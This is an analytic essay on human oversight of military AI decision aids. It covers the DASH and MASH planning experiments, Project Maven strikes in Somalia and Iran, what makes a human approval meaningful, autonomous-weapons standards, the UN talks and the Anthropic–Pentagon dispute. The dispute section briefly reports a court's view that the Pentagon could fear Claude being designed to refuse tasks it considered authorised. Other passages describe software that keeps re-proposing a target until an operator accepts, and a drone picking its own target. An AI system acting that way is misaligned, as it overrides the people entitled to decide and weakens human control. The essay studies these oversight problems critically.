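Another remedy is to plant wrong advice in training exercises so that supervisors practice catching it. Lyell and Coiera's finding about varying accuracy suggests this could keep people alert, but it does not show that the effect would last after the exercise. Planting errors could also cause algorithm aversion. Horowitz and Kahn cite research in which people distrusted a normally reliable system after seeing it fail. Exercises should therefore score supervisors on accepting right advice as well as rejecting wrong advice.

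Planting errors in training exercises takes no time during a real alert, but making them as rare as real errors takes a lot of training time. At ten seconds per object, an exercise with 20 errors lasts about 17 minutes if one recommendation in five is wrong, and more than five and a half hours if one in a hundred is. The shorter exercise teaches supervisors what errors look like, but may not prepare them for a shift on which errors almost never happen. Twenty errors are also too few to measure one person's catch rate precisely. A supervisor who catches 15 could have a true rate anywhere from about 51% to 91%.

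Showing the software's track record beside its advice takes perhaps a second or two. The cadets' response to the description of the adviser suggests that some people will use such information, while the public sample's response suggests that others will ignore it. The descriptions were unrelated to the advice's accuracy, so the experiment cannot show whether a true track record would improve decisions.

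The depot also has to choose the right record. An overall accuracy of 95% would mislead a supervisor if only 28% of hostile calls were right, as in the earlier example with rare hostile objects. Patriot's success against missiles was similarly poor evidence that it could recognise friendly aircraft. A useful record would cover the same kind of advice in similar conditions, such as "hostile calls about small boats at night: 6 of 20 were right". Records for rare attacks will contain few cases, so the display should show counts to let the supervisor see how little evidence there is.

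The *Vincennes* case most clearly supports requiring a second source. The investigation concluded that a quick look at the air-defence officer's console would have shown the aircraft climbing. That would have taken a second or two, whereas a closer camera look at the depot might take 20 seconds and a call to the harbour office longer.

The second source has to be independent of the first. Three other people on the *Vincennes* supported the report that the aircraft was descending, but the investigators could not establish that they had concluded this independently. The second source also has to work, and the Patriot crews could not count on that.

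Crowe objected that nobody can double-check every report during a battle. He proposed that air-defence officers confirm or reject the important ones, particularly those that change the situation just before a decision to fire. The depot could similarly require a second source before any action that might injure someone, or before dismissing a boat whose track may have been swapped. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, the US defence secretary also announced changes to the Aegis displays and psychological testing for operators. Moving altitude to the main screen could make a check faster, but psychological testing would not give a healthy operator more time or information.

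These checks mostly apply to advice the supervisor has noticed, so they do little about errors of omission. For those, the depot could extend its random audits to live alerts by adding one dismissed object to her queue each time, which would take ten seconds.

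## Does faster advice make better decisions?

The depot's supervisor might recover the time taken by second looks, random audits and calls to the harbour office if software did more of the other work. The case for faster advice requires that machines produce sound options sooner than people do, that people can judge those options in the time saved, and that earlier decisions lead to better outcomes. A sound plan that arrives in a second is of little use to a supervisor who can't tell it from a bad one, and she gains nothing by choosing quickly if the boat is still an hour away.

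### Are the machines' options sound?

Much of the public evidence comes from the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), a series of experiments in Las Vegas. Software companies and a military coding team quickly built tools for air battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during an operation, and tried them on simulated problems. A larger experiment, MASH (M for "multi"), then combined the companies' tools.

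| Experiment | What the software did | Reported speed | Reported quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Suggested possible actions | Decisions seven times faster | Errors "on par" with people's |
| DASH 2, mid-2025 | Chose which available system to use | Answers in under 10 seconds | Accuracy "on par" with people's |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Built complete plans | Up to 90% faster | 97% viable for the best machine solutions, 48% for people's |
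| MASH, May 2026 | All three tasks in sequence | Five or six jobs in the time of one | No figures |

DASH 1 has the most fully described method. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) reports that crews first worked through a scenario without the tools, then faced similar scenarios with them. Because the tools always came second, some of the improvement may be due to practice. Practice probably can't explain a seven-fold drop in decision time, but it could easily produce a small gain in accuracy.

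At least three figures exist for the software's speed advantage over staff in DASH 2. Major General Robert Claude told reporters that staff took about 16 minutes to produce three plans, while software produced ten in roughly eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) gives a 400-fold difference in time per plan. The wait for a complete set of plans was 120 times shorter. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, put the gain at 16-fold, according to Collins (2026), in *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management*. All three figures could be correct if they measure different things. The most useful figure for a commander would include the time people spend checking the software's answers.

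Accounts of the quality of the DASH 2 plans also differ in emphasis. Henley's official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, says the software was about as accurate as humans. Claude said that not all the plans were viable and that the errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather. Both can be true if the human plans had as many faults. In one case, 70% of a tool's recommendations were valid, and a single adjustment "would have" raised this above 90%. That figure is a prediction, and the corrected tool still has to be tested on new problems.

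The DASH 3 result looks much stronger, but it compares the best machine solutions with typical human ones. DVIDS, the US military's media service, quotes Ohlund as saying the "best in machine-class solutions" were 97% viable and tactically valid. That phrase could mean the best of the seven teams' tools, or the best plans from several tools. The 48% figure for people is their typical performance. A fair comparison would compare the typical tool with the typical crew, or the best tool with the best crew.

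Choosing the best result afterwards also rewards luck. If seven tools each produced valid plans 70% of the time and judges scored 20 plans from each, the highest-scoring tool would get about 84% on average. A depot that bought this tool would still get valid plans only 70% of the time, even though nobody had reported a false figure. Collins repeated the 97% without the word "best", so the figure seemed to apply to AI systems in general.

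The speed figures for DASH 3 don't quite match either. People typically took around 19 minutes and the software took less than one, a reduction of at least 95%. The headline figure, however, was "up to 90%", which may include some human work or use a different baseline. The DVIDS account does not explain how many plans the judges scored, what made a plan viable or whether the judges knew which plans came from software. There appears to be no full public technical report on DASH.

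The simulation also did not fully include weather, which was where DASH 2 had gone wrong, so staff introduced effects such as airfield closures by hand. Ohlund said his team saw no hallucinations (incorrect or irrelevant outputs), but a plan with no obvious errors can still depend on a sensor that cannot see through cloud.

In MASH, each tool uses the previous tool's output, so errors can build up as they do along the depot's chain of steps. In Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, an Air Force captain describes completing five or six jobs in the time his team had needed for one a week earlier. He does not compare the error rates, and his team had also had a week's practice. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, Ohlund said that data analysis was still going on.

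The experiments are good evidence that software can produce plans much faster than people, but weaker evidence that the plans are sound, especially in conditions the experiments did not include.

### Three hundred options for each problem

In DASH 2, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. A person who spent ten seconds on each of one tool's solutions would need nearly 17 hours to review them all. In one hour, she could review about 18 per problem.

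The software's ranking determines which options the decision-maker sees. Collins reports that the tools ranked their recommendations by the situation and the commander's intent, and usually included reasons. Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, who commanded the unit that hosted the experiments, told SIGNAL Media that a human would always make the final decision. But that person chooses from the software's list, and is no more likely to pick a good option ranked 200th than one the software never found.

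Ranking can also push flawed options to the top. Suppose the depot's software proposes 300 ways to send guards to check the twelve objects, and 30 of them use a shore path that floods at high tide. The software has no tide data, so it ranks those 30 first as the fastest. The other 270 would work, but the supervisor does not have time to read that far down the list. The software's reasons would not help her spot the problem, because they would cite the short distance and leave out the tide.

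An overall validity rate would not reveal this problem. The depot needs to know how often the first few options are sound, since people use those. It could also ask the software for three plans that differ in substance, such as one by road, one by boat and one that sends only a drone. A mistake about the shore path would then make only one of the plans unusable.

Checking plans takes time even when the list is short. By Claude's figures, the software saved almost 16 minutes and produced ten plans. If a person checks all ten, the time saved is lost once each check takes more than about 95 seconds. Checking only the first three is faster but again depends on the ranking. Subtle errors make checking harder, because finding a missing sensor may require nearly as much expertise as writing the plan.

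Whether faster advice improves decisions also depends on how an organisation uses the time saved. The captain in MASH had needed 50 minutes to an hour per job, and doing five or six jobs in that time leaves about ten minutes for each. His team could instead have done one job in ten minutes and spent the other forty checking it. If commanders respond to faster tools by assigning more jobs, the second premise fails even though the tools work as promised. Critics raised this concern about military targeting at a hearing in Washington in September 2026, warning that it may move faster than people can authenticate (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

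### When does an earlier decision help?

Suppose a boat is 80 seconds from the jetty and the guards need 30 seconds to get there, so the supervisor has 50 seconds to decide. Deciding after 10 seconds is no better than deciding after 45, because the guards would arrive in time either way, and the extra 35 seconds might be enough to get a second camera image. If the boat is only 40 seconds away, she has 10 seconds to decide, and advice that takes 20 seconds comes too late.

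Faster advice is very useful just before a deadline but adds little well ahead of one. It can do harm if it leads a decision-maker to act before useful evidence arrives. Acting early is safer when the response can be reversed, such as sending a drone for a closer look, than when it is an attack, which may be impossible to correct. Evidence that faster systems improve outcomes would have to come from real operations, and Project Maven has the longest public record.

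### What Maven does with drone video and other data

Project Maven is a US programme that applies computer vision to drone footage. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after protests about its role, and the data company Palantir took over. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) describes how contractors trained software on large collections of images and video to detect objects in new footage. The investigation also covers Palantir's Maven Smart System, which then combined feeds from drones, radar, satellites and text in one display to help users detect threats, study patterns of movement and track targets.

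Faster detection can give commanders decisions they would not otherwise have faced. In October 2019, US special forces raided the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi's compound near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most surveillance was on the compound when Maven, the US military's AI system, detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, according to the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. The ground commander called in an attack.

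A survivor named Barakat told NPR that he and two friends were driving home from work at an olive press. The attack killed both friends and blew off his right arm. The US military rejected his claim of civilian harm and never released the results of a second review, according to *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026).

Maven correctly detected a vehicle, but the detection could not establish who was inside or what they intended. If fighters had been on their way to the compound, the early warning might have saved the raiding soldiers. If Barakat's account is correct, the men would probably have driven home unharmed had nobody noticed them. One case cannot show which outcome is more common, but it shows why detection speed is a poor measure of the quality of the decision that follows.

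### The 2026 war with Iran

Maven's role in the war has been widely debated, but there is much less public information about it. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that US forces were handling more targets, and faster, with technology that combined satellite images, radar, human intelligence and other data. Maven Smart System does this kind of work, but that description does not establish which targets it proposed or how often a person rejected its advice.

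Press reports gave a figure of 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. This average doesn't show how long someone had to judge each target, because many may have been fixed sites that analysts had chosen long before the war. If so, the figure mostly measures how many aircraft and missiles the US could use in a day, and the decisions were spread over months or years.

Some time pressure remains even when strikes are planned in advance, because sites change. Albergotti's sources describe a human review in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If each review took ten minutes, fourteen people could review 1,000 targets in a twelve-hour shift. Two people would have less than a minute and a half per target in the same shift. The number of reviewers and the time they spent would therefore be more informative than the number of targets.

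The strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, which killed more than 150 people, is hard to use as a simple argument against speed. Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, blamed people for the error. They said the surrounding Revolutionary Guard compound had probably been on a target list the US had compiled over decades. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and public information identified the school, but analysts either missed this or did not add it to the database.

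On this account, the analysts had years to discover the mistake, so a slow process did not protect against it. Albergotti argues that software comparing old and new images, or even an internet search, could have found the school. This is plausible, but the school is easier to find afterwards than among thousands of sites when nobody knows which entry is wrong. If such software also flagged 20% of harmless changes, reviewers would have about 200 extra cases for every 1,000 sites. It is unclear whether anyone requested a computer-vision check of the site before the strike.

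A Ukrainian drone developer drew a different lesson, telling Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, that the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. Both views could be right if the data were out of date and the campaign moved too fast for the error to be noticed. Confirming that would require records of the final review.

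### Strikes in Somalia before and after Maven

Maven also arrived in Somalia in December 2017, according to Manson. Shabibi's investigation, published in November 2026 by Airwars and The Intercept, compared Airwars' records for the two years before and the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of the investigation, gives these figures, from which the deaths per strike follow by division:

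| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the rise in civilian deaths accompanied the rise in strikes. If the number of deaths per strike had stayed at 0.39, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The other 19 deaths come from the higher number of deaths per strike. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, from roughly 9 of 64 to at least 31 of 153, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

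US policy changed at about the same time. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which loosened a requirement for near certainty that the target was present and civilians would not be harmed. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. The Nation's *Trump’s Killing Spree in Somalia Is Just One Assault* counts 48 US strikes in Somalia during Barack Obama's eight years as president and 219 during Trump's first four-year term. These changes could have increased both strikes and deaths without any new software.

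Maven may still have contributed. The Intercept notes that more strikes would be consistent with Maven's goals of finding more targets and shortening the time between finding and attacking them. Manson reports that the first models were less than 30% accurate at detecting objects in new terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10% accurate. These figures may not apply to Somalia, where much of the early training footage came from.

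The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used Maven, so the investigation can't separate Maven's effect from that of the policy changes or show that Maven caused the extra deaths. It still undermines the claim that Maven made strikes safer in Somalia, because supporting that claim would require evidence that deaths would have been higher without Maven.

Palantir replied that its technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". The reported statement gave no figures, and the article contains no reply from the Pentagon. Earlier official counts were far lower than Airwars'. The Intercept (2020) reported that US Africa Command had acknowledged only two civilian casualties, a woman and a child, from more than a decade of operations in Somalia. A Pentagon inquiry into their deaths in a 2018 strike found that the forces involved had followed standard procedures, according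 to the Pulitzer Center (2023). Because the two sides' counts of civilian deaths differ so widely, even a complete list of strikes that used Maven would not establish Maven's effect.

### The case for speed

The case for these systems is strongest when an attack is already under way. A crew facing incoming missiles may have less than a minute to respond, and waiting means accepting the damage. The inquiry into the Patriot incidents accepted that a heavy missile attack would, for this reason, require automatic operation. An opponent with faster software can also shorten the time available to everyone else. *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026), a paper on a planning tool for small US Army units, argues that leaders without such tools will be at a disadvantage as both sides make decisions faster.

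Defenders can also point out that people working without the software are often exhausted and have too much to do. Claude called it an "eye-opening experience" to sit at a battle manager's screen and see how much information arrived. At the depot, software that cut the time per object from fifteen seconds to ten would let the supervisor judge all twelve objects instead of eight. If overloaded staff produce viable plans only 48% of the time, leaving them without help also harms people.

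Software could give planners more options, including less harmful ones. A tired planner may stop at the first plan that works, while software could find another that avoids a road full of civilians. It could also check a target against more sources than a person has time to read. Such a check might have saved the school in Minab.

These are good reasons to use fast software for urgent defence and for routine work that takes people away from judgement. They are much weaker reasons to speed up attacks on fixed sites, where a few more hours of checking may make little difference to the attacker. Whether software suggests less harmful options also depends on what it is trained to do. In AGAMOTTO's early training, the software gained points for killing enemies and lost them for losing friendly soldiers or hitting obstacles. The published list of rewards has no penalty for harming civilians, so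 this version was not trained to prefer plans that spared them.

### Which outcomes are missing?

The DASH accounts report speed, the number of options and, in some cases, validity. They do not report how many flawed recommendations people noticed and rejected, which is the most direct test of the second premise. They also do not report the quality of the final decisions after people had checked and changed the software's plans. A tool with 90% valid plans could lead to worse decisions than one with 80% if its mistakes were much harder to notice.

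The Air Force Research Laboratory's human-performance unit recorded workload in DASH 2 and again in another experiment in July 2026, but Henley and ExecutiveGov report no workload figures. Corbett has put off examining the time and mental burden on leaders until a later in-person study.

An experiment could test the first two premises by giving three groups of crews the same problems. The first group would work without the tool, the second would use it and take on more problems in the time saved, and the third would use it and spend that time checking. Each set of recommendations would include a few with known, subtle flaws. The researchers would count how many flawed plans each group approved and how many good ones it rejected, using judges who didn't know which group had written which plan. If the second group did poorly and the third did well, that would mean the tool was useful but the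 crews needed a limit on their caseload.

Testing the third premise requires records from operations. For each decision, a military would have to record the software's recommendation, how long a person spent on it, any evidence that arrived too late and what the object turned out to be. It would also have to count deaths and injuries on every side, including among the people it was defending, and compare similar cases with and without the software. The records should include decisions not to strike, because a count of strikes alone leaves out the mistakes that checking prevented.

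## What counts as a human in the loop

When software writes the plans and ranks the options, the main safeguard left is often a person who has to approve them. That person may consider a plan carefully or approve it as a formality, and a record of only who approved it and when doesn't show which happened.

### When an approval is a decision

Suppose the depot's software has swapped two tracks again and given a fishing boat the hostile boat's history. It proposes that the guards stop the fishing boat by force, which could injure the crew, and the supervisor has to approve or refuse.

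Her approval is a real decision only if it depends on the facts about the boat and affects what happens to it. To judge those facts, she needs enough time, relevant information and the competence to use it. To affect what happens, she needs the authority to refuse, and her refusal has to take effect.

A weakness in any of these five conditions reduces the value of the others. If each holds in 90% of cases, independently of the rest, all five hold in only about 59% of cases (0.9⁵). If refusals never reach the guards, the figure is zero, and a better display or more training will not raise it.

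### Removing one condition at a time

The first thing she could lack is time. She has only ten seconds for each of the twelve objects, but a closer camera look takes 20 seconds and her answer another 5. She could spend 25 seconds on this boat and leave about 8.6 seconds for each of the other eleven objects, but five such proposals would need 125 seconds, more than the two minutes she has. Whether she has time for any of them therefore depends on how many approvals the depot asks for. If she refused every proposal she could not check, she would protect the fishing crew but also fail to stop the hostile boat.

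Even with a full minute to decide, an operator who sees only the line "boat 1: hostile, 90%" learns nothing that would distinguish a fishing boat from an attacker. She needs a current picture and a warning that the tracks may be swapped. She also needs to know who is aboard or nearby, because the threat level doesn't include the danger to bystanders.

Once the supervisor has the picture, her competence matters. A newcomer may miss the nets and slow wake that an experienced supervisor notices. If the software puts the probability of hostility at 60% and the newcomer's answers are no better than guesses, her approval leaves it at 60%. Approval from someone with the best-case error rates in the simulated radar experiment would raise it to about 97%. An incompetent supervisor still makes a decision and may be responsible for it, but her approval doesn't protect the fishing crew.

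An operator can lack the authority to refuse even when her screen has a refuse button. Suppose she recognises a contact as a fishing boat, but her orders are to follow the software unless the shift manager agrees to overrule it, and the manager takes three minutes to answer the phone. Pressure can have the same effect without a written order. If her depot investigates every wrong refusal but no wrong approvals, she has good reason to approve whenever she is unsure.

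Finally, she may refuse too late. The guards may have left as soon as the software made its proposal. Or the depot may use approval by exception, where the proposal goes ahead unless she objects within ten seconds. If the proposal takes three seconds to reach her screen and her answer takes three seconds to travel back, she has four seconds to decide. Software can also make a refusal ineffective by proposing the same boat every minute until she, or the next person on shift, accepts.

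Even when all five conditions are met, a supervisor can approve proposals without examining them, and experiments on automation bias suggest that some people will. The conditions give her the opportunity to decide, but only her record can show whether she uses it, including how often she catches wrong proposals planted in exercises.

### What the standards require

The best-known US standard is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports the International Committee of the Red Cross's position. Its *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) covers the demands of Stop Killer Robots, a coalition campaigning for "meaningful human control".

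*What is Human in Judgment?* quotes the 2023 Political Declaration on military AI, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, and a provisional May 2025 text by the UN's group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons.

| Standard | Wording or demand | Closest condition |
|---|---|---|
| US directive | Weapon designs must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | None in particular |
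| Meaningful human control | Ban autonomous weapons that target people or that people cannot meaningfully control, and restrict others | Potentially all five, but it names none |
| Red Cross | Ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restrict others | Information about what the weapon will do |
| Political Declaration | Train personnel to understand a system's capabilities and limits | Competence |
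| UN expert group | "Detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias" | Whether the person uses the opportunity to decide |

None of these passages sets a minimum time for a decision. The US wording requires designers to make human judgement possible, but it does not require anyone to approve each attack. Its defenders can argue that "appropriate" has to be flexible, because intercepting a missile allows far less time than a planned raid. But that flexibility also makes violations hard to prove. The wording alone would not stop a manager from calling ten seconds per boat appropriate on a busy night.

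"Meaningful" is as open to argument as "appropriate". The difference between "judgment" and "control" is more useful, and a good standard would require both. A supervisor who recognises the fishing boat but cannot stop the guards has judgment without control. If the refuse button always works but the supervisor has no picture of the boat, the supervisor has control but can exercise little judgment.

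The Red Cross position depends more on the weapon and its targets than on the person at the screen. Under this position, a weapon that selected and attacked the two people walking along the depot's shore would be unacceptable, however small the permitted area. A weapon that attacked small unmanned aircraft might be acceptable with restrictions, if its effects were predictable. This approach doesn't require agreement on how many seconds count as control, but it does require a definition of "predictable".

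These differences matter when countries fight together. According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site, Australia's coalition partners have three policy formulations, including the US one, all based on the same law. Two officers in one command post could therefore have the same legal duties but different instructions about what their approval involves.

The Department of Defense directive does not cover unarmed platforms or systems that are not weapons. Even if the depot belonged to the US military, the directive would not cover its camera drones and probably would not cover its ranking software, although the ranking largely decides which boat the guards stop.

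*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, proposes that software count as a weapon system in its own right if it combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. That would close the gap, but the definition would need a clear boundary, since maps and message systems also contribute to attacks. Just Security argues for updating the Pentagon's definitions without replacing them.

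### US policy in 2026

The directive was due for an update in 2026. A presidential memorandum of 5 June, NSPM-11, gave the defence secretary 90 days to issue one and required a review every year after that, according to CSIS. The deadline fell on 3 September. In mid-August, the official list in the Department of War's *DoW Issuances* still showed the January 2023 edition, and no public report of a new one seems to have appeared by early December. ("Department of War" is a secondary name for the Defense Department under an order of September 2025, as the Congressional Research Service (2026) explains.)

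NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story, describes targeting guidance that the Pentagon revised in April without announcing it. The guidance envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also suggests that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems, but warns that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas.

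The guidance describes current systems as having a human in the loop because a human initiates actions. By that definition, a supervisor who approves a proposal from software might not be in the loop, although the usual definition would include her. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This is compatible with the guidance, which is about future systems. But the statement does not define "critical", and dismissing a hostile boat might not count as a critical decision.

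NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes a Senate bill that would forbid the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". The bill does not define this judgment, so it would write the directive's phrase into law without clarifying it. It would also require the department to report to Congress on incidents involving autonomous weapons. This requirement could be more useful, because outsiders now have few records they can use to check how human approval works.

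### The UN talks

International negotiations on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Before the treaty's review conference in Geneva in November 2026, the expert group agreed on elements of a possible instrument, but not on whether the instrument would be legally binding.

The conference ended early on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. It gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend what legal form it should take. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. The Red Cross regretted that there was no clear mandate for one.

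Around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The Ukrainian news site LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026) reports, citing The Guardian, that Russia drew out the negotiations. It lists Ukraine, which is fighting a war in which many drones are used, among the countries that supported or would accept a protocol.

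The convention's 128 member states decide by consensus, so one country can block a mandate in Geneva however many others support it. In October, a call for negotiations had won the support of 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee, where resolutions need only a majority.

Autonomous weapons are already subject to the laws of war, which require attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. The dispute is over whether countries also need specific rules on human control.

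### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A related dispute in the United States is over whether a company that supplies AI may limit how the military uses it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, would not allow their use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon insisted on being free to put technology it had bought to any lawful use, as Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* describes.

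Anthropic argued that current models are not reliable enough to make lethal decisions safely. The Pentagon replied that private companies should not dictate how it conducts operations, according to TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'*. The Pentagon says its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously, so the restriction on weapons seems to matter mostly for future use.

In February 2026 the government labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk and barred military contractors from doing business with it. On 27 August a federal judge in California ruled that this was unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that she rejected the government's claim that Anthropic could retain secret access to its models in military systems.

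On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, made under a different rule. The Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority found the Pentagon could reasonably fear Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the Pentagon considered authorised. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and barring contractors from using it in defence work. Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal. Neither ruling settles how much human control a weapon needs.

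### Deciding in advance

A person can also control a system before it starts, by limiting where it may act, for how long and against what. Suppose the depot let its software send guards to stop any boat it classified as hostile, without further approval. Six harmless boats an hour use the channel, and the software wrongly classifies 5% of them as hostile. If it were allowed to act anywhere in the channel for an hour, it would wrongly stop 0.3 boats on average. Limiting it to ten minutes would reduce that to 0.05.

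The depot could also restrict the permission to a strip beside the jetty, where a harmless boat strays in only once every two hours. A ten-minute permission would then cause about 0.004 wrongful stops, roughly one-seventieth as many as the original arrangement. A permission can also be limited by type of object. If the software is allowed to act only against small uncrewed aircraft, it may still make mistakes, but they are less likely to injure anyone.

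A drone test in September 2026 apparently used a limit of this kind. Amir (2026) reports in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* that a Swedish drone chose and bombed a target, relying on a map that a person had drawn. This is a press account, and judging the drone's reliability would require a first-hand test report from the developer. One success is also little evidence of its error rate. The arrangement is still a useful case for asking whether control exercised beforehand is enough.

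Someone who draws a map beforehand can study the area for hours, ask colleagues and consult a lawyer, which someone who approves a strike in ten seconds cannot do. But the person drawing the map knows less about the object the drone will hit, because it may not have arrived yet, and her information gets older while the system runs.

Suppose she checks that the strip beside the jetty is empty, and harmless boats stray in at random, on average once every two hours. The chance that at least one enters is about 8% over the next ten minutes and about 63% over two hours. Her decision to use the same map could therefore be careful for a ten-minute mission but reckless for one that lasts an evening.

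On a closed test range, where the person drawing the map knows what is there and can keep everyone else out, drawing it might be almost the whole decision. In an estuary with ferries and fishing boats, she would also need a short time limit, software that reliably recognises the permitted targets, and a way to stop the system if something changes. Even these would not be enough where the targets are people, because a soldier may surrender or be too badly wounded to fight, which makes attacking him unlawful, and a map drawn in advance cannot show this.

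### Authorising an action in stages

Staged authorisation divides one approval into several smaller ones. In *Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions*, Agrawal, Cleland-Huang and Steghöfer (2020) describe DroneResponse, a system they were developing with emergency services for river rescues. A drone that detects a possible victim with enough confidence raises an alert and starts tracking. The drone commander looks at the images and confirms the sighting. The incident commander confirms it again and sends a boat.

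People can change the drones' permissions during a mission. A drone with a low level of autonomy has to ask before it starts tracking. If the weather turns bad and the image software was not trained for those conditions, the operator can require a drone to ask before tracking, even if it didn't have to before. The depot could do something similar by requiring approval for more actions at night or after two tracks cross. Agrawal and colleagues' paper is about designing such arrangements, so it does not establish that people make better decisions with them.

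Staged authorisation could also apply to weapons, with a checklist that operators must complete before release. A checklist can prevent operators from skipping a step, but they could still tick every box without thinking, so the stages are more useful if each requires different evidence. At the depot, the supervisor might first match the boat to a current picture, then check for bystanders, choose a response, and confirm that nothing has changed.

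If each of these four steps takes five seconds, the sequence takes 20. The guards need 30 seconds to reach the jetty, so there is time for all four steps when a boat is 80 seconds away, but not when it is 40 seconds away. The depot should decide beforehand which steps to drop when time is short, because a supervisor in a hurry may drop the wrong ones.

### A second approver and an abort command

A second approver can catch mistakes that the first one misses. If each misses 20% of wrong proposals independently, both will miss only 4%. But if the second approver copies the first one's answer half the time, both will miss 12%. The second approver should therefore answer before seeing the first one's answer, and preferably look at different evidence, such as the harbour office's records.

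Requiring two people to approve a proposal also blocks more good ones. If each person independently refuses 10% of good proposals, together they block 19%. Two approvers therefore make more sense for an action that might injure someone than for sending a drone to take a closer look.

An abort command lets someone stop an action after it has started, but only if the command takes effect in time. Suppose the guards take 30 seconds to reach the fishing boat, and an abort takes ten seconds to reach them and make them turn back. The supervisor then has 20 seconds after they leave to change her mind. The display should count down those 20 seconds instead of the time until the guards arrive, or she may believe she can still stop them when she can't.

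Some actions have almost no such interval. A bomb may be impossible to recall once it has left the aircraft, so the last chance to abort comes before release. An abort button also gives little protection if nobody is watching after the approval, and at the depot the supervisor has probably moved on to the next object by then.

### Behaviour when a link fails

A drone that loses contact cannot ask for approval or receive an abort, so someone has to decide beforehand what it should do. Its designers could have it return home, land, keep watching, or continue its mission. Agrawal and colleagues' work on low batteries shows that no single answer suits every mission. Most drones return to their launch point when power runs low. Discussions with the US Navy led to a different rule for searches for someone who had fallen overboard. If a drone had found the person and no other help was near, it would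 stay and land in the water as a beacon. A human operator could override this and send it home.

The depot's camera drones do little harm if they keep watching while the link is broken. But permission to use force rests on information that the supervisor can no longer update, so the safest rule is for that permission to expire when the link fails, unless she has explicitly approved an exception.

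That rule makes jamming the link an effective defence, because every weapon stops when it loses contact. This is one of the strongest practical arguments for autonomous weapons in wars such as the one in Ukraine. A military could accept the argument for a drone that has already locked on to a tank a person chose, since the approval still applies to the same object. The argument is much weaker for a drone that would have to find a new target on its own.

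### Logs, testing and review

Logs can help distinguish decisions from formalities if they record enough. For each approval, the depot should save what was on the screen, which items the supervisor opened, how long she took and when her answer took effect. If checking the camera takes 20 seconds and half the approvals took less than three, at least half did not include that check. Nobody can make this comparison from a log that shows only "approved by supervisor, 22:14".

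Testing has to include the people as well as the software. According to the Department of Defense, the directive requires, among other things, that a weapon has performed adequately under realistic conditions. For the depot, that would mean a tired supervisor, a broken link and twelve objects, some with wrong labels. A test with one boat and an alert engineer would mostly measure how well the software works.

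Review after use depends on someone being assigned to do it. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, the US Congress's watchdog, published a survey of ten officials developing AI projects for the Pentagon. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that three of them did not know whether their systems would be continuously monitored after deployment. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI.

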